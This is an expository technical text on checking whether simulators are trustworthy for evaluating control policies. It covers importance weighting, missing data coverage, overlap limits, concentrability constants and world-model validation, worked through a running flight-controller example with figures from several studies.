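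This formula does not include the number of validation points, so adding any number of measurements in the other three regions would leave the 2.5 unchanged.

The calculation uses the simulated visit shares, which may also be wrong. If the real aircraft spent 30% of its time past the stall and divided the rest in the same proportions as before, its average error would be between 2.5 and 17.5.

### How the gap disappears from the score

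Neither of the usual weighted scores shows that validation data is missing past the stall. Dividing the weighted sum by 200 gives 3.2, which is correct only if the post-stall error is zero. Dividing by the total weight gives 3.56. Since 3.2 + 0.1 × 3.56 is also 3.56, this score is correct only if the simulator is as accurate past the stall as it is on average elsewhere.

The average weight falls below 1 by the share of time the policy spends in states with no validation data. For the flight controller, the average is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the share of time past the stall. Similarly, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, for choices among actions, the expected average weight and the share of choices without data add up to 1.

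An average weight below 1 can show that the policy visits states with no validation data, but some estimators hide this. KLIEP, which models the weights as a sum of bumps, forces them to average 1 over the validation points, and dividing by the total weight has the same effect. Clipping makes the average harder to interpret because it lowers the average even when no more data are missing. For example, clipping the near-stall weight at 4 lowers it to 0.7. The effective sample size does not show the missing data either.

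The average weight can also be noisy. In the flight example it is exactly 0.9 because the engineers calculate the validation shares from the same 200 points. If they knew the true weights and drew 200 points at random, the average would have a standard error of about 0.12, so a result of 0.9 could easily occur by chance. Counting how many of the policy's simulated states fall in regions without data is more direct.

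### Choosing among actions nobody has tried

Sachdeva and colleagues studied systems such as online shops that choose a product to recommend to each visitor and record a reward, for example a purchase. The shop's owners want to use old records to find a better policy, but the old system never showed some products to some visitors, a problem called deficient support.

The standard estimate weights the recorded rewards by ratios of action probabilities. It leaves out actions that the old system never tried, which has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero. This makes the estimate cautious if rewards run from 0 to 1, because zero is then the worst possible reward, but optimistic if they run from −1 to 0, because zero is then the best.

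For example, suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one −0.7. The bad policy chooses untried actions 60% of the time, and each would earn −1. The estimate omits this loss of 0.6 and gives the bad policy −0.1, the same as the good one. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by the range of rewards times the largest share of untried actions in any candidate policy.

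As with the rewards from −1 to 0, the best possible value for a simulator error is zero. Suppose the engineers compare their controller with another that spends 60% of its time past the stall and divides the rest in the same proportions. The second controller's weighted total is 1.4, compared with 3.2 for the first, so its simulation looks more accurate even though it spends most of its time in states that nobody has measured. If the engineers divide by the total weight, both controllers score 3.56.

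Sachdeva and colleagues tested several remedies on two datasets. The first was CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The action was choosing a label, and a correct label earned a reward of 1. A partly trained network with 57% accuracy produced the records. They set any probability below 1% to zero and increasingly concentrated the network's probabilities on its most likely labels, which left more and more labels untried. The second dataset came from credit-card transactions with 28 features. They used 20 features as the context and the other eight as the rewards for eight possible actions.

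Plain weighting got worse as the share of untried actions grew. Shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] made it much worse, although the shift does not change which policy is best. Forbidding all untried actions removed the bias but gave poor results, probably because it often ruled out the best action.

Predicting the missing rewards with a regression model worked well while the model was good. When Sachdeva and colleagues removed some of its input features, the policies that relied on it became much less accurate. They recommend instead limiting how often a policy may choose untried actions. This needs no regression model, and with it the accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of untried actions rose from 43% to 81%. (The paper labels these figures error rates, but they are highest for the selection method that could see the right answers, so they must be accuracies.)

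To decide how strict the limit should be, they used the rewards of the rarest actions in the records in place of the rewards of untried ones. The flight controller's engineers could similarly use the near-stall error of 6 for post-stall flight, which would give a total of 3.8. But they would be guessing that the aircraft behaves similarly on both sides of the stall.

The experiments also leave out the effect of actions on later states, which matters in flight. A recommendation does not affect who visits the shop next, but a single untried command can put an aircraft into a long series of states with no validation data.

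### More variables, less overlap

Weighting works only if the recorded variables determine the error, which is a reason to record more of them. However, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tradeoff in comparing treated and untreated people. Adjusting for more characteristics makes it more plausible that the comparison is fair, but it also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment, so fewer people have a counterpart in the other group.

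The flight controller's engineers would face the same conflict if they added pitch rate. Suppose all ten near-stall measurements came from slow approaches, while half of the policy's near-stall time follows fast ones. The share of time without data then rises from 10% to 30%. If errors can be anywhere from 0 to 50, the range of possible totals widens from 3.2–8.2 to 2–17. The wider range is better justified, because the narrower one depends on assuming that slow approaches are informative about fast ones.

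D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, calculate how demanding overlap becomes as variables are added. Their two groups are treated and untreated people, but the calculation also applies to validation points and policy states. Suppose there are equally many of each, and that the values of the variables never make either source less than 10% likely. The weights then lie between 1/9 and 9. If the p variables are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the two groups' means is at most

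√(1/(0.1 × 0.9) − 4) / √p ≈ 2.67/√p

This is 1.9 standard deviations for two variables and 0.4 for 45. So with many variables, the weights can stay within these limits only if the policy's average state is close to the data's average on most variables.

Small differences between the policy's states and the validation data add up across variables. Suppose each variable follows a bell curve, and the policy's average is half a standard deviation away from the data's. With one variable, the best possible classifier can tell a policy state from a validation point 60% of the time. With 45 independent variables, it is right 95% of the time, and the average squared importance weight is about 77,000. It would then take about 77,000 validation points to give as much information as one measurement at a state the policy visits. Bell curves never reach zero, so any state the policy visits could in principle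 appear in the validation data, but 200 points would be practically useless.

Researchers often respond by trimming, which means dropping the cases that have almost no counterpart in the other group. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share they can keep is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by the minimum probability they require. If the best classifier is right 99% of the time and the minimum is 0.1, they can keep at most 10% of the cases. The result then describes only those cases, which could be a small and unrepresentative part of a policy's flight.

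The limits are looser if the variables are strongly correlated. Engineers can also require less overlap if they know that the error depends on only a few variables. For example, if it depended only on angle of attack and pitch rate, the states the policy visits would have to overlap with the data only in those two variables. But engineers can check this assumption only where they have measurements.

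### Finite and infinite weights

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) examine how much harm missing data can do when a policy learns by copying an expert. A mistake can take the policy to a state the expert never visited. The policy has no example to copy there, so it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run.

The table gives upper limits on the number of extra mistakes in a run of T steps for three regimes of covariate shift. Here ε is the mistake rate on the expert's recordings and C is the largest weight. The last column uses T = 100, ε = 0.01 and C = 8.

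| Regime | Limit on extra mistakes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy: the policy can copy the expert exactly | 0 | 0 |
| Middle: it cannot, but the expert visits every state it visits | T × C × ε | 8 |
| Hard: it cannot, and it visits states the expert never does | T² × ε | 100 |

In the middle regime, training with accurate weights lowers the limit to T × ε, or one mistake in the example if the weighted mistake rate is also 0.01. In the hard regime, some weights are infinite and the limit allows a mistake at every step. The remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the policy reaches.

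Spencer and colleagues call the middle regime "Goldilocks" and suspect that it is common in practice, but their experiments do not test this. Simple copying performed within the expert's margin of error on nearly all of the seven standard control tasks they tried, so those tasks were too easy to show whether weighting helps.

The flight controller's simulator is not accurate everywhere. If it were, the choice of validation points would not matter, as in the easy regime. For 90% of the policy's time, the largest weight is 8, as in the middle regime. The policy spends the other 10% in the post-stall region, where there is no validation data and so no finite weight. Reporting only that the largest weight among the validation points is 8 would be accurate but would omit this region.

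### Familiar states and unfamiliar actions

Validation data can also be missing for some actions in states that the measurements cover well, and a map of flight regions would not show this gap. Suppose test pilots made only gentle elevator movements in level flight, while the policy makes abrupt ones during a quarter of its level flight. This adds another 5% of the policy's time without validation data, and the range for the total becomes 3.15 to 10.65.

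This problem is common in world models, which are learned simulators that usually predict video from an image and a series of actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls it the action-coverage gap. For example, a driving simulator learns from recordings of human drivers. It has no data to support its predictions about actions those drivers never took, yet a new driving policy may take them often.

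Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for such simulators. At the first level, the video only has to look realistic. At the second, different actions must lead to different outcomes. At the third, developers must declare the conditions and run length for which the simulator is valid, and reject any test outside them. At the fourth, developers must be able to tell the simulator's failures from the policy's. At the fifth, simulated results must agree with real ones within the declared conditions.

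Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators and found that the one with more realistic video followed the commanded actions less well. They acknowledge that no general method exists yet for declaring the valid conditions and detecting when a test leaves them. Their proposal therefore describes what evidence to ask for, but there is little proof so far that this evidence is sufficient.

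In *WorldSimProbe*, Co, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar actions affect six world models of robot arms, with more than 18,000 test cases. In one test, they applied the actions recorded for one task in the scene of another, then compared the arm's motion in the predicted video with its motion in a physics simulator. The predicted motion tended to be less accurate when the actions were less like those usual for the scene, with an average rank correlation of −0.433.

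The world models could also predict success where the physics simulator predicted failure. In a block-stacking task, the physics simulator showed lasting failure once a change to the actions reached 0.05 on the scale that Co and colleagues used. Lasting failure began at 0.374 in one world model and at 1.78 in another. A test in either model could therefore count a policy's actions as successful when they would have knocked the stack over or missed it.

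Human reviewers accepted 42.2% of the videos as following unfamiliar actions, while an automatic judge, a vision-language model, accepted 91.7%. Engineers who relied on that judge would have missed most of the videos that people rejected.

Co and colleagues also trained robot policies on data generated by three of the world models, for one task. Success on standard trajectories was between 78% and 86% for all three. On unfamiliar trajectories it was 53%, 34% and 21%. A test limited to standard trajectories would have hidden most of the difference between the models. The study used a physics simulator as the reference throughout, so the results do not show how far any of the predictions were from a real robot's behaviour.

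### Bounds on the unmeasured error

Engineers who cannot measure the post-stall error can still report a range. If they are sure the error cannot exceed 50, the total lies between 3.2 and 8.2. The 3.2 also has sampling noise, with the standard error of 0.38 calculated earlier, so a 95% interval would widen the range by about 0.75 at each end.

They can also work backwards from the largest total they would accept. If that total is 5, the average post-stall error can be at most (5 − 3.2)/0.1 = 18. Aerodynamics experts may find it easier to judge whether an error of 18 is plausible than to predict the error. But this limit depends on the simulated visit share of 10%. If the real share were 30%, with the rest of the time divided as before, the limit would fall to about 8.4.

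A smoothness assumption can narrow the range. Suppose the error changes by at most L for each degree of angle of attack. Then for any angle x and any measured angle y,

error at x ≤ error at y + L × |x − y|

Suppose the nearest measurement is an error of 9 at 10.5 degrees, and the policy's post-stall flight is at 15.5 degrees. With L = 2, the error there is at most 9 + 2 × 5 = 19, and the total is at most 5.1.

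But the engineers would have to justify that value of L. In the earlier example that divided the near-stall region, the average error rose from 3 to 9 between the lower and upper halves, whose centres are one degree apart. This suggests that L is at least 6, which raises the limit on the post-stall error to 39 and the limit on the total to 7.1. Measurements can show that a proposed L is too small, but not that it is large enough for angles where nobody has flown. The assumption is especially doubtful at the stall, because the airflow over the wing can change abruptly there.

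### Extrapolating with physical laws

Physical laws can justify stronger conclusions than smoothness alone. Because of them, data from northbound flights also apply to a southbound flight. The Department of Defense's simulation manual allows this kind of extrapolation.

*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* reports a test on real equipment. TCV is a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. The paper studies the rampdown at the end of each experiment, when instabilities often get worse and the plasma is hard to simulate. Its simulator combines physical equations with a model learned from 311 experiments, only five of which were in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor.

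The researchers used reinforcement learning in this simulator to plan plasma shutdowns, and the plans significantly improved the relevant measures in high-performance experiments. They also predicted the outcome of an experiment with 20% more plasma current than the baseline before running it. They describe its success as evidence that small extrapolations can work. This result supports a modest step beyond the data on one machine, but it is unknown how much further it is safe to go.

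The laws of motion still hold after an aircraft stalls, but they do not by themselves give the forces on the stalled wing. Foster and colleagues examined an airliner simulator whose extrapolated values misstated the aircraft's stability. The flight controller's engineers would need measurements from a stalled aircraft, or a more detailed model already checked against one.

### Keeping the policy where the simulator is good

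Another option is to train the policy to avoid states where the simulator is unreliable. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* for a controller on the TCV tokamak. The controller sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold the plasma in a chosen shape. They trained it entirely in a physics simulator that was generally accurate but known to represent some conditions poorly.

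Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated run and penalised the policy whenever the run reached poorly modelled conditions, so the policy learned to avoid them. They call this "learned-region avoidance". They used the same method to train the policy to stay within operating limits, such as the largest safe current in a coil.

The controller then ran on the real machine without further training. In a test that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the shape. Degrave and colleagues had considered 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable targets. The controller also produced several more difficult shapes and, in another test, held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for the full 200 milliseconds.

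This is good evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulator with known weaknesses to real hardware. It is weaker evidence for avoidance specifically, because Degrave and colleagues also modelled the equipment's delays and noise and varied uncertain plasma properties during training. They also knew where their simulator was poor, and designers can't write a condition to keep a policy out of a badly modelled region unless they know the region is badly modelled.

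The flight controller's engineers could end each simulated flight, with a penalty, when the angle of attack reaches 11 degrees. This would train the policy to stay below 11 degrees in the simulator, but a real gust could still push the aircraft past the stall at 12 degrees. To leave room for the 4-degree gust in the earlier example, the engineers would have to set the limit near 8 degrees. They could also fit the real aircraft with a monitor that switches to an ordinary autopilot at the limit.

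If slow flight near the stall is the best way to do the task, a policy that stays below 8 degrees will do it less well, much as Sachdeva and colleagues' policies did when they could not choose untried actions. A less strict rule would limit the share of time past the stall. Reducing that share from 10% to 2% would narrow the range of the unknown part of the total from 5 to 1.

### Real trials under the policy's own conditions

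The most direct remedy is to run the policy on the real system, starting from conditions that represent its intended use. The policy then visits states in the same proportions as it would in use, so engineers can take an unweighted average. But hardware trials are expensive, and a few dozen give only a rough result.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a small number of real trials with many simulated ones. They choose test conditions at random and simulate all of them, then choose some of these at random for real trials as well. The estimate of the policy's real score is

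average simulated score over all conditions + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

For example, suppose the simulated average is 0.70, and the real robot scores 0.12 lower on average than the simulated one in the paired trials. The estimate is then 0.58. This estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, because the paired trials measure the bias under the same conditions.

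Badithela and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They had about 120 real objects and repeatedly drew 60 of them for the paired trials. They used one policy trained only on picking up a tomato and another, π0, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects.

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
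| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations gave a 90% confidence interval with an average width of 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the 60 real trials alone.

The simulations help only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both kinds of score have the same variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5, which fits all three results in the table. Even when ρ is above 0.5, adding simulations eventually stops helping, because the paired trials limit how precisely the engineers can estimate the bias.

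The guarantee also requires the paired and additional conditions to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had too few real objects for this, so they took the additional simulated objects from libraries of 3D models and removed the kinds with no real counterpart. If the remaining objects were easier or harder to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be somewhat biased.

For the flight controller, such trials would show how often the real aircraft stalls and how wrong the simulator is when it does. The results would apply only to conditions like those of the trials, so flights on calm days would not be enough for a controller that must also work in gusts. The trials could also miss rare failures, since 60 flights without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%.

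If flying past the stall is too dangerous, a safety pilot could take over whenever the angle of attack reaches 11 degrees. If this happened in 12 of 60 flights, the engineers could estimate, without the simulator, that the controller reaches 11 degrees in roughly 12% to 32% of real flights. The error beyond 11 degrees would still be unknown.

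## Coverage when the policy is retrained: the narrow-passage experiment

Sixty real flights show where one controller goes. If the engineers then retrain it, the flights describe a controller they no longer plan to use. Coverage figures have the same limit, because they compare the validation data with the states one policy visits, and retraining changes which states it visits.

Validation itself can lead to such a change. Suppose the flight controller's engineers find that their simulator models the aircraft inaccurately near the stall, so they correct the simulator and retrain the controller in it. The table shows two invented outcomes. In one, the correction makes simulated stalls harder to recover from, and the new controller flies faster to avoid them. In the other, the correction makes recovery easier, and the new controller stalls more often.

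| Controller | Level flight | Turns | Near stall | Post-stall | Time in regions with at least 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% |
| After "harder recovery" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 80% |
| After "easier recovery" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 30% |

Every row uses the same 200 validation points. A score of this kind can change by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new visit shares, which is 0.3 for the second row and 0.2 for the third. Both changes in the table equal that limit.

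The correction also changes the simulator's errors. The old measurements still describe the aircraft, so the engineers can run the corrected simulator from the recorded states and calculate new errors. But if they used all ten near-stall points for the correction, those points no longer count as validation data. Even if one point is enough to cover a region, coverage for the "easier recovery" controller then falls from 70% to 30%.

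### Old recordings and newer policies

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in a standard training method in *Live in the Moment*. The method fits a neural-network simulator to all the data so far, trains the policy in it, collects more data with the new policy, and repeats. They plotted the states and actions of successive policies for simulated robots and found little overlap. As mentioned earlier, the simulator had larger errors on data from recent policies. Training it to convergence on all the data hardly reduced its error on new data, so too little training did not explain those larger errors.

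To favour data from policies similar to the current one, they calculated ξᵢ for each past policy i, the average total-variation distance between its choice of actions and the current policy's, and set

weight of policy i = (1/ξᵢ) / (sum of 1/ξ over all past policies)

The current policy's distance from itself is zero, so it received a weight at least as large as any other policy's. For example, if three past policies have distances of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the current policy gets the same weight as the closest of them, the past policies supply 9%, 18% and 36% of the training data, and the current policy also supplies 36%. With equal weights, each of the four would supply 25%.

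The table compares the total rewards with those from equal weighting and from weighting recent policies more. The middle column gives the best of four settings.

| Simulated robot | Equal weights | Weights by age | Weights by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Wang and colleagues compared the policies' actions because it is hard to estimate from little data how the states they visit differ. But two policies with similar actions can end up in different states. For example, a policy that pulls an aircraft's nose up slightly more than another at every step could eventually stall it. Wang and colleagues also warn that a simulator fitted this way may generalise poorly because it concentrates on the current policy. They recalculate the weights in every round, and the weights guarantee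 nothing about the next policy.

### A constant for a whole set of policies

An assurance that survives retraining has to cover policies that do not exist yet. Theorists of reinforcement learning use a worst-case coverage constant for this, also called the concentrability coefficient. For a set of policies, it is

C = largest value of d(s,a)/v(s,a) over all states, all actions and all policies in the set

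For every policy in the set, d is then never more than C × v, so the average error under d is at most C times the average error under v.

C is 8 for both the original flight controller alone and the three controllers in the table if the engineers leave out post-stall flight. Including it makes C infinite for the original controller. If the set includes every policy that stays in the other three regions, C rises to 1/0.05 = 20, because one of those policies could spend all its time near the stall.

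Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, credit the original definition of the constant to Munos's *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* (2003). Earlier guarantees for learned policies depended on the largest error anywhere, but most fitting methods minimise an average squared error. Munos proved bounds that use such averages. Chen and Jiang's version compares the data with the visits at each step of a run separately. The visitation distribution is a weighted average over those steps, so their constant is never smaller than the C above.

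They also prove that C can be very large however well engineers choose the data. A system with two actions at each of 20 steps, where every sequence of actions leads to a different end state, has 2²⁰, or about a million, end states. At least one of them must have no more than about a millionth of the data, and some policy reaches that state on every run, so C is at least a million. Even if each of SitCov's 20 million cells had equal data, a policy that stayed in one cell would make C 20 million.

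C is smaller when many paths lead back to a few underlying situations. Chen and Jiang consider a policy that sees images of a small grid of squares. The number of possible images can be unlimited, but well-chosen data keep C at or below the number of squares times the number of actions, which is 100 for 25 squares and four actions. *Tutorial notes on Sampling Based Fitted Dynamic Programming* uses a version of C that averages over steps, and suggests that estimating performance from samples would probably be impossible in systems without such a limit.

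A policy that nobody would use can also determine the constant C. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good option and a bad one, where most of the data come from the good one. If 1% of the data come from the bad option, a policy that always chooses it raises C to 100. Engineers can avoid this by leaving such policies out of the set, but then they have to be sure that training won't produce one.

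Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, use the average of the squared ratio instead of its largest value. For the original flight controller, without the post-stall region, that average is about 3.6. If the error is constant within each region, the average squared error under v is 3.5, so the weighted total is at most √(3.6 × 3.5), or about 3.6. The true total is 3.2, and the bound from C = 8 is 8 × 1.5 = 12.

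### A game between a simulator and a policy

Dann and colleagues aim to train a simulator that stays accurate when the policy changes. They describe the task as a game between two players. One adjusts the simulator, and the other looks for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most:

smallest, over simulators, of the largest, over policies, of |V in the world − V in the simulator|

Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so Dann and colleagues also give a simpler version in which a critic replaces the second player. They train the critic, a neural network, to score real next states higher than simulated ones, but limit how steeply its score can change between states. With a limit of one unit of score per unit of distance, the largest possible difference between the average scores of real and simulated next states equals the Wasserstein distance. For example, if the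 real aircraft reaches 70 metres per second and the simulator predicts 68, a critic that uses speed as its score gives a difference of 2, the largest the limit allows.

The critic's loss is this difference averaged over the data. Combining it with the Wasserstein form of the simulation lemma gives

largest value gap over the set of policies ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × C × (critic's loss + critic's shortfall)

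L again limits how steeply the policy's simulated value changes between states, and the shortfall accounts for any part of the difference that the critic misses. With γ = 0.99, L = 1, no shortfall and a critic's loss of 0.01, the gap is at most about 1 when C is 1 and at most about 8 when C is 8. Dann and colleagues use unnormalised visit counts, which make the constant C/(1 − γ), or 800 when C is 8. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold if the data miss states that the policy visits.

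They next turn the search for the worst policy into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem by keeping the real system but replacing the task's reward with the simulator's one-step error. A policy trained on this reward learns to visit the states where the simulator is wrong. In the flight example, it would receive a reward of 6 per step near the stall and 1 in level flight, so it would stay near the stall and might go past it.

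Dann and colleagues prove only that the largest value gap is at most γ × L times the largest total error, although they call the two problems equivalent. The gap can be far smaller than this limit. In one of their examples, a television shows static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static can still value every policy correctly, but its one-step error is large, so an error-seeking policy could earn a high reward by staying in front of the television.

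The method improves the simulator by repeatedly collecting data where the critic finds large errors and refitting the simulator. Suppose the flight controller's engineers added 90 measurements in proportion to the error in each region. They would add 10 in level flight (error 1), 20 in turns (error 2) and 60 near the stall (error 6), for totals of 150, 70 and 70. C would fall from 8 to about 1.7 for the original controller, and from 20 to about 4.1 for all policies that stay in these three regions. If post-stall flight were included, C would still be infinite.

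Dann and colleagues do not prove that C falls in general. One of their guarantees assumes that C stays limited in every round, and their convergence proof concerns a quantity that does not include C. They report no values of C for their experiments. They point out that a falsely high error score corrects itself, because the next round collects data where the score is high. A falsely low score might persist, because the method would collect little data there.

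### A gap in a wall

The first experiment uses a square with sides of length 1. An agent starts near the left edge and has to reach the right edge, moving at most 0.1 in each direction per step. A vertical wall down the middle of the square has a single gap 0.1 high. Wind in the gap and just in front of it pushes the agent down by 0.05 per step.

Dann and colleagues first collected data with a random policy that started from evenly spread positions. A simulator that adds each command to the current position predicts most of these moves well, but it is wrong at the wall and in the wind. An agent that heads straight for the middle of the gap is level with the gap's lower edge after one step in the wind and facing the wall after two. In a simulator without wind, the same agent passes through the gap, so a policy trained there would learn a route that fails in the wind.

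If the passage is a square with sides of 0.1, it takes up 1% of the area. A policy that crosses at full speed needs about nine moves and makes roughly one of them in the passage, so it spends about 11% of its time there. If the data is evenly spread, the ratio of the policy's share of time in the passage to the data's share is about 11. A policy that stayed in the passage the whole time would raise the ratio to 100.

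After the first round, the critic gave high error scores at the wall and in the windy passage. Much of the data in the next rounds was collected in front of the gap, and the final simulator correctly predicted that the wind pushes the agent down. Dann and colleagues show this with maps and give no error figures. The maps show that the critic found the badly modelled region. However, Dann and colleagues report no comparison with a simulator given the same amount of additional random data, so it is unclear how many measurements the critic saved.

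### Errors in five simulated systems

A second experiment used five simulated systems with 3 to 23 state variables. Each had regions where small changes have large effects, such as states where a foot touches the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The initial data contained few points from these regions. The baseline simulator was fitted to these data alone by least squares. The table gives root-mean-square prediction errors, averaged over five runs.

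| System | All test states: baseline | All test states: new method | Sensitive regions: baseline | Sensitive regions: new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

In the sensitive regions, the error fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On the pendulum, the average error over all test states rose by 38%. Dann and colleagues attribute this rise to the simulator using more of its capacity for the sensitive states.

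The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it collected further data and the baseline did not. Dann and colleagues do not say how many samples either one used. In HalfCheetah, the baseline's error was almost the same in the sensitive regions as elsewhere, and the new method reduced both by the same factor. Additional data alone might explain that improvement. The test points were spread evenly over all states and actions, so these errors are not averages over the states that any policy visits.

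The new method also had what Dann and colleagues call generative access, meaning it could put the system into any state, try any action and observe the result. This is easy in a computer model, but engineers cannot start an aircraft test at an arbitrary speed, attitude and angular rate, and in some states they could lose the aircraft.

A further test on Hopper limited the weight of the new samples in training. The error in the sensitive regions was 0.077 with a maximum weight of 3 and rose to 0.119 with a maximum of 10, where it also varied more between runs.

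### Training a new policy in the finished simulator

The last experiment comes closest to testing retraining. Dann and colleagues used two methods to collect a million steps each on four control tasks, with physics simulations in place of the real systems. They then trained a new policy entirely in each learned simulator and measured its reward in the original physics simulation.

The baseline collected its data with a policy trained only to do the task. The policies trained in its simulator failed to reach a meaningful reward in three of the four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, controlling a pendulum, and reaching with a jointed arm. They succeeded only in balancing a pole that was already upright. Averaged over five runs, the new method's policies came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks.

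Both methods used the same number of steps, so this comparison is fairer than the one with five systems. In the baseline, the policy that collected the data and the policy trained afterwards pursued the same reward, yet the first policy's data were usually not enough to train the second. One likely reason is that a new policy starts by making certain mistakes that a competent policy soon stops making.

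Dann and colleagues rewarded the new method's data-collecting policy with an equal mixture of the task's reward and the critic's error score. They explain that a policy rewarded only for finding errors might use its samples on irrelevant motion, such as a robot tumbling after a fall. With the mixture, the policy mostly looks for errors in states that a competent policy could reach, which in effect makes the set of policies smaller. They also trained the final simulator on the collected data with an ordinary log loss, so the choice of data probably accounts for much of the advantage.

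At 50 steps a second, a million steps would take about 5.6 hours of flight. That is modest, but for much of that time the policy would, by design, steer toward states where the simulator is wrong. Dann and colleagues say their method assumes engineers can choose what to sample from the real system. Where this is impossible, they suggest reweighting a fixed dataset, but they did not test this.

### One constant or a new figure each time

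The worst-case constant depends on the validation data and on which states the policies visit in the real system. Correcting the simulator does not change it, as long as the engineers keep the same validation data and the retrained policy is in the set of policies considered. A figure for one policy has to be recalculated after retraining, which takes only new simulated flights and a count. The simulator's remaining errors can distort that count, but the worst-case constant is even harder to determine because it depends on real visits under every policy in the set.

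The constant is also often too large to be useful. For any policy that stays in the flight controller's three measured regions, C = 20 limits the average error to 20 × 1.5 = 30. The table of regional errors gives a much tighter limit from the same data. The highest average error in any of these regions is 6, so the policy's average error would be at most 6 if the error is the same throughout each region.

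Engineers who know the likely range of policies can use it to plan measurements. For each region, they take the largest visit share of any policy in the set. The sum of these shares is the smallest possible C, and they can reach it by dividing the measurements among the regions in proportion to these shares. For the three controllers in the first table, the largest shares are 0.30 in level flight, 0.50 in turns and 0.40 near the stall, which add up to 1.2. With the same total of 200 measurements, taking 50, 83 and 67 in these regions would lower C from 8 to 1.2, again leaving out post-stall flight.

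They could also set limits that every retrained version must meet. Suppose a controller may spend at most 50% of its time near the stall and at most 2% past it, and the post-stall error cannot exceed 50. If the simulator and its regional errors stay the same, the highest possible average error is

0.50 × 6 + 0.48 × 2 + 0.02 × 50 = 4.96

This is just below the limit of 5 used earlier. It applies to any retrained controller that stays within these shares on the real aircraft, which the engineers would have to check in flight. The original controller spends 10% of its simulated time past the stall, so it would not qualify.
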